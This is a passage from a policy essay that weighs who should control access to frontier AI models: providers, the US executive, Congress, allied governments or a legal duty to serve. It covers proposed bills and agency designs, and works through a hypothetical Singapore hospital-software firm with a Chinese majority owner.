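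The costs of replacing American AI are quite different from those of replacing GPS. Once Europe had its satellites in orbit, it needed to maintain and replace them, but the service they had to provide stayed much the same. A national frontier model would need a bigger investment every year to keep up. Europe had to wait until 2016 for Galileo's first services, while a government that loses a hosted model can switch to a published one within days if it has the chips. Leaving American AI is therefore quicker and cheaper than leaving GPS was, but a country that leaves will probably have to accept a model several months behind the frontier.

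## Who should decide which countries and firms get access

Most countries will probably keep using American models because the alternatives are several months behind, so it matters who can cut off their access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that access now depends mainly on the export offices of two governments, the terms of service of a few companies and the deals individual states can negotiate. They don't expect this arrangement to last once more of the economy depends on AI.

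The decision could lie with the provider, the executive branch of its government, the legislature or a group of allied governments. Another proposal would remove most of their discretion by requiring providers to serve every lawful customer. Some people support several of these options. Dario Amodei, for example, runs a company that chooses its own customers and also wants a statute and an alliance of democracies.

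Deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell to anyone is different from deciding who may buy it. Lutnick's June order restricted the buyers because officials doubted the safeguards. Most of the reforms under discussion mainly concern safeguards, not buyers, so they would leave much of the dispute about countries and owners unsettled.

### The provider, under its own terms

A provider knows its own safeguards, sees how customers behave and can close an account within minutes. If several providers decide separately, a customer wrongly refused by one may still get access from another. OpenAI already supplies some Chinese-owned firms, though Anthropic refuses them. Anthropic writes that the United States and allied democracies build the most capable models and that "it's essential that this remains the case". A company that believes this has a principled as well as a commercial reason not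 to help Chinese rivals catch up.

Amodei makes the best objection in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June order. He recalls companies such as the East India Company that captured governments or began to act like them, and he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposes regulation and dividing power inside the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission.

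The trust may restrain Anthropic's executives, but it gives a customer who is refused access nobody to complain to. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a provider's legal obligations are to its shareholders, its creditors and its home government, which excludes foreign customers such as a hospital in Nairobi. Competition helps these customers only while providers decide separately whom to serve. On 26 June a foreign company could get neither GPT-5.6 nor Mythos 5, because US officials had intervened with both providers.

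### The executive, by order

The case for letting the executive decide rests partly on speed and secret information. An intelligence service may know that a company in Berlin is a front for Russian military intelligence but be unable to reveal how it knows. Passing a bill takes months, which is too slow to stop a jailbreak that can spread in hours. A government order can also bind every American provider, and the president, unlike Amodei, answers to voters. David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, defended the June order by accusing Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

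Even some of the administration's opponents accept part of this case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would be subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

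The think tank worries most about favouritism. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. Under secret rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back a model that competes with one his family has invested in. These examples are hypothetical. The same discretion would let a president reward one foreign government and punish another without giving a reason, and people in those countries can't vote him out.

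The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the export control itself. It argues that such controls depend on inspecting physical goods. Officials record serial numbers, assess storage sites and visit buyers to check that the goods are where they should be, but a hosted model has nothing physical to inspect. An American can also forward Fable 5's answers to anyone abroad. R Street also objects that Lutnick published no criteria, gave no notice and singled out a disfavoured company. Its analyst Adam Thierer thought Anthropic had invited such controls but still called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

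R Street's argument about enforcement is right for Fable 5, which has too many users to vet, but it goes too far for Mythos. Anthropic vets each organisation before giving it access to Mythos and receives every request, whereas a chipmaker can't see what a buyer does with a chip. The complaint about arbitrariness is harder to answer because it would apply to any technology. An administration could address much of it by publishing criteria and applying them to every company, but the next administration could withdraw them just as easily.

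### The legislature, by statute

Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Amodei had asked for something similar in his essay. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can fly. He wants outside testers to check each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

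Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists several ways to provide that protection. The agency could act only on specified violations, for example when an evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to ask a court for the remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose a provisional one, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

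Lutnick's letter would have failed most of these tests, since he did not go to court and he left comparable models on sale. But under Anthropic's framework only the developer can challenge a decision, so Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, could not.

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford outside evaluators more easily than a newcomer. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern, since the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

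*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) focuses more on what happens after someone reports a problem. Rasser works at SCSP, the think tank that studied Chinese distillation. He wants Congress to create an independent review agency with remedies short of a shutdown.

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
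| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

For an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it imposed a temporary order. The order would then lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and explained its decision in writing within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout.

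The June order lasted only 18 days, so a 30-day deadline would not have ended it sooner. The choice of remedies would have mattered more. If Amazon's jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, a patch and monitoring would have been enough, and Fable 5 could have stayed on sale in the meantime.

Sceptics doubt that anyone can review a frontier model in 72 hours when developers spend months testing their own. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking one claim about a model it had already tested before release. This assumes the agency is well equipped, but CAISI, the existing government testing centre he would build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

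The industry might also capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June order already began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which no independent body had checked. That is true, but the June order is a low standard for comparison, and a captured agency could do damage for much longer than 18 days. His safeguards are a better reply: fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published findings, and funding from Congress rather than from the companies.

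A legislature can at least set out such powers in law, as the European Union has done. Its AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a published legal basis for demanding information about general-purpose models and evaluating them. RUSI contrasts this with the American order of 2 June, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models officials preview.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

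*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards.

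Their comparison mentions no rule on which countries or foreign firms may use a model that the government has not blocked, though it is short and may have left one out. The July version of FRONTIER covered the ownership of developers but not of their customers. It would have required AI companies above a certain size to tell the Commerce Department who owned them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

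Other bills would also affect foreign users. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Rep. Lieu's office complains that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". A bipartisan bill announced by Sen. Schiff's office (2026) would help AI companies share information about distillation by foreign adversaries. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* bill, concerns chips.

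| Bill | Main purpose | Effect on foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Test models and block dangerous ones | A block would presumably affect everyone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make sure developers can shut models down | A shutdown would presumably affect everyone |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology | Direct, but BIS would choose which users to exclude |
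| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for exports of certain chips | Limits where foreigners can run models themselves |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Let companies share information about threats | Helps providers identify customers to refuse |

An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have dealt with exports of AI systems directly by letting BIS require licences for them. Its supporters warned that an American company could otherwise sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024). The bill never became law.

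Of the current bills, the Remote Access Security Act would give officials the clearest power over foreign users but set few limits on how they use it. The SAFE AI Act has a related weakness. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the rules meant to accompany it would take effect only after 18 months.

### Allied governments, by agreement

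A US statute could treat American companies fairly and still cut off every foreigner. Just Security reported that after the June order Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate the kind of assurance they already seek for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners beforehand, exempt allies and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. Foreign buyers of its AI technology packages would get enforceable guarantees of continued service. If officials had to stop general access in an emergency, allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams responding to attacks would keep access.

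Rasser proposes a more modest start, in which the United States and its allies first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align their export controls only in the long term. He admits it is hard to explain why allies should join an American-led system after June, but argues that they mostly use American models anyway and can't examine them properly alone.

Amodei's plan is the most ambitious. He wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and make membership so attractive that other countries want to join. But he doesn't offer members a guaranteed right to use American models, which is what the Europeans lost in June.

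All these agreements exclude some countries. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official who asked for trusted partners to help work out the controls, represents a rich state with close ties to Washington. But the UAE is not a democracy, so it would probably have to wait under Amodei's scheme. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are British, argue more broadly that every state without a frontier developer, including countries such as India and Kenya, needs assured access for its own defence.

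RUSI warns that restrictions will widen the gap between countries with and without advanced AI and push developing economies towards other suppliers. It mentions Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile, announced in February 2026. Such projects give a country a fallback but no say in who may use Claude or GPT.

One possible answer is to start with a wider group. Rasser suggests an existing international network for testing AI, whose ten members include Kenya and Singapore, and would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Membership would give these governments influence over the tests but no right to use the models.

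Even a close ally can't be sure that Washington will keep its word. A written duty to consult would have helped Britain argue for its testers' access in September, but Britain could not have made Washington comply.

### A duty to serve every lawful customer

Few people argue that AI firms should have a general duty to serve customers. Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, have proposed non-discrimination rules for parts of the AI industry, drawing on the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. They are mainly concerned with monopoly rather than foreign access.

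Krikorian comes closest to proposing a procedure. He wants a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and independent checks before a model is shut off. He argues that the power to shut off a model needs governing, rather than the model itself. He is criticising the government, but a company can cut off a customer just as completely. Amodei supports a much narrower right. He thinks anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

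The argument for a general duty is that customers can't bargain when they need a service and only a few companies sell it. Lawmakers have already dealt with this problem in banking. Under a 2014 EU directive, a bank that refuses a legal resident a basic account normally has to give its specific reason in writing and explain how to complain. It may close such an account only on grounds listed in the directive, and usually has to give two months' notice.

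A similar law for frontier models would first list the grounds for refusing service, such as unpaid bills, a failed identity check, evidence of hacking or distillation, or a legal ban. A provider could not refuse a customer for having a Chinese majority owner unless public law made that a ground. The provider would have to give notice, perhaps 60 days, except when an account was being used for an attack, and give reasons specific enough for the customer to answer. If those reasons would reveal how it detects misuse, it could show them to an independent reviewer instead. The customer could appeal to a body that the provider didn't control and that published its decisions. The service would continue until that body ruled.

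Continuing service during an appeal is the weakest part of the proposal. At the rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in July, a rival could collect about 26 million exchanges during a 30-day appeal. A limit of 10,000 requests a day, enough for many small firms, would reduce that to 300,000. But the researchers in Shanghai used only about 5,000 answers, so a limit would reduce the loss without preventing it. The law could let providers suspend large AI developers immediately and continue service for everyone else.

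A duty to serve would also have to fit with sanctions. It would not apply to companies covered by the US Treasury's 50 percent rule, but it would be difficult to apply to companies that might be covered. The Treasury can fine a provider for serving a sanctioned customer even if the provider didn't know, so a cautious provider will refuse anyone who looks doubtful. The duty would then expose it to a penalty for refusing as well. To avoid this, the Treasury would have to answer providers' questions quickly and protect providers that relied on its answers. Service could continue during a dispute about sanctions only if the Treasury had licensed it.

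A duty under American law might do little for customers abroad. American courts generally assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a law protecting a clinic in Ohio might not protect one in Singapore. Congress could extend the duty to foreign customers, which would protect them against Anthropic's ownership rule. But an exception for public law would still let the US government shut them out, and Lutnick's order, if lawful, would have fallen under that exception.

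Other countries could impose their own duties, but these can conflict with US law, as has happened in Europe. After US sanctions on Iran returned in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the evidence suggested Telekom had ended the contracts to comply with those sanctions, the company would have to prove it had another reason. The court also told national judges to weigh the losses Telekom might suffer if it couldn't end the contracts. An American AI company would be in a harder position, because it can't ignore a US order. It could also leave a small market such as Singapore rather than accept a duty there, though the EU would be harder to give up.

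### A hospital software firm in Singapore

Suppose a firm in Singapore makes software that summarises patients' notes for hospitals. A medical equipment company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of the firm, and neither company is under sanctions. The firm wants to use a generally available model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

| Who decides | Does the firm get access? | Who would hear its complaint? |
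|---|---|---|
| Provider | Not from Anthropic, possibly from OpenAI | The provider, then usually a private arbitrator |
| US executive | Yes, until an order covers it | Commerce officials or a court, with poor odds |
| US legislature | Yes, if the model passes and the provider is willing | Perhaps nobody, if only developers can appeal |
| Allied governments | Depends on whether Singapore joins and how members treat Chinese owners | Singapore's government, on the firm's behalf |
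| Equal-access duty | Yes, if the duty extends abroad and no public law forbids it | An independent appeal body |

A statute of the kind Anthropic proposes would hardly change the firm's position, because Anthropic could still refuse the firm over its owner even if the agency found Fable 5.2 safe. Rasser's scheme could make the firm's position worse. If the agency ordered "narrower access" to a model, the provider would have to choose which customers to drop, and a foreign firm with a Chinese owner would be an obvious candidate.

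An agreement between governments might not help either. Singapore was in the middle tier of Biden's rule on model weights, so it can't count on being treated as a close ally. If it did join an agreement, the other members might still insist on excluding Chinese-owned firms, since keeping technology from adversaries is part of the purpose of Amodei's coalition. As a member, Singapore could at least argue for an exception for hospitals.

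Only the equal-access duty would make Anthropic justify refusing this particular firm. The firm doesn't train large models, and its requests would mostly be about patients' notes. Anthropic could present any evidence it had that the parent company was using the account for something else. Without such evidence, it would have to serve the firm until a legislature decided that a Chinese majority owner was reason enough to refuse it.

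### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the models are. R Street considers the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards an ordinary software bug that Anthropic could patch. Amodei thinks frontier models already need a regulator like the one for aircraft and may soon resemble nuclear materials. If R Street is right, a shutdown is likely to do more harm than the bug. If Amodei is right, someone has to be able to stop a model within days, and that power shouldn't belong only to a company that loses money by using it. But the danger is a reason to restrict everyone who can't use a model safely, and doesn't by itself justify treating a hospital supplier in Singapore differently from one in Sydney.

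Whether to refuse firms access based on who owns them depends on whether ownership predicts misuse. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-owned firms and 100,000 other foreign firms want access, and that 1 percent of the Chinese-owned firms would misuse it, ten times the rate of 0.1 percent among the others. Refusing all the Chinese-owned firms would still stop only 10 of the 110 firms that would misuse a model, and it would turn away 990 harmless ones.

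These numbers are invented, and a supporter of the rule could fairly reply that the ten might do most of the damage. Anthropic's own figures on Alibaba and DeepSeek suggest this. But if most of the damage comes from large AI companies, a rule against those companies and their subsidiaries would prevent much of it and let the hospital supplier keep its access. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing how often it banned Chinese-owned customers for misuse before September 2025, compared with other customers of similar size in the same industries.

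The sides also disagree about whom a provider should answer to, and better data won't settle that. Defenders of company discretion think a provider mainly owes its customers what their contracts promise. Sacks expects a provider to put safety first when officials ask. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to recognise that their decisions now affect other countries' cyber defences. A duty to serve goes further, because the provider would owe the Singapore firm a reason for denying it access even if the two had never signed a contract.
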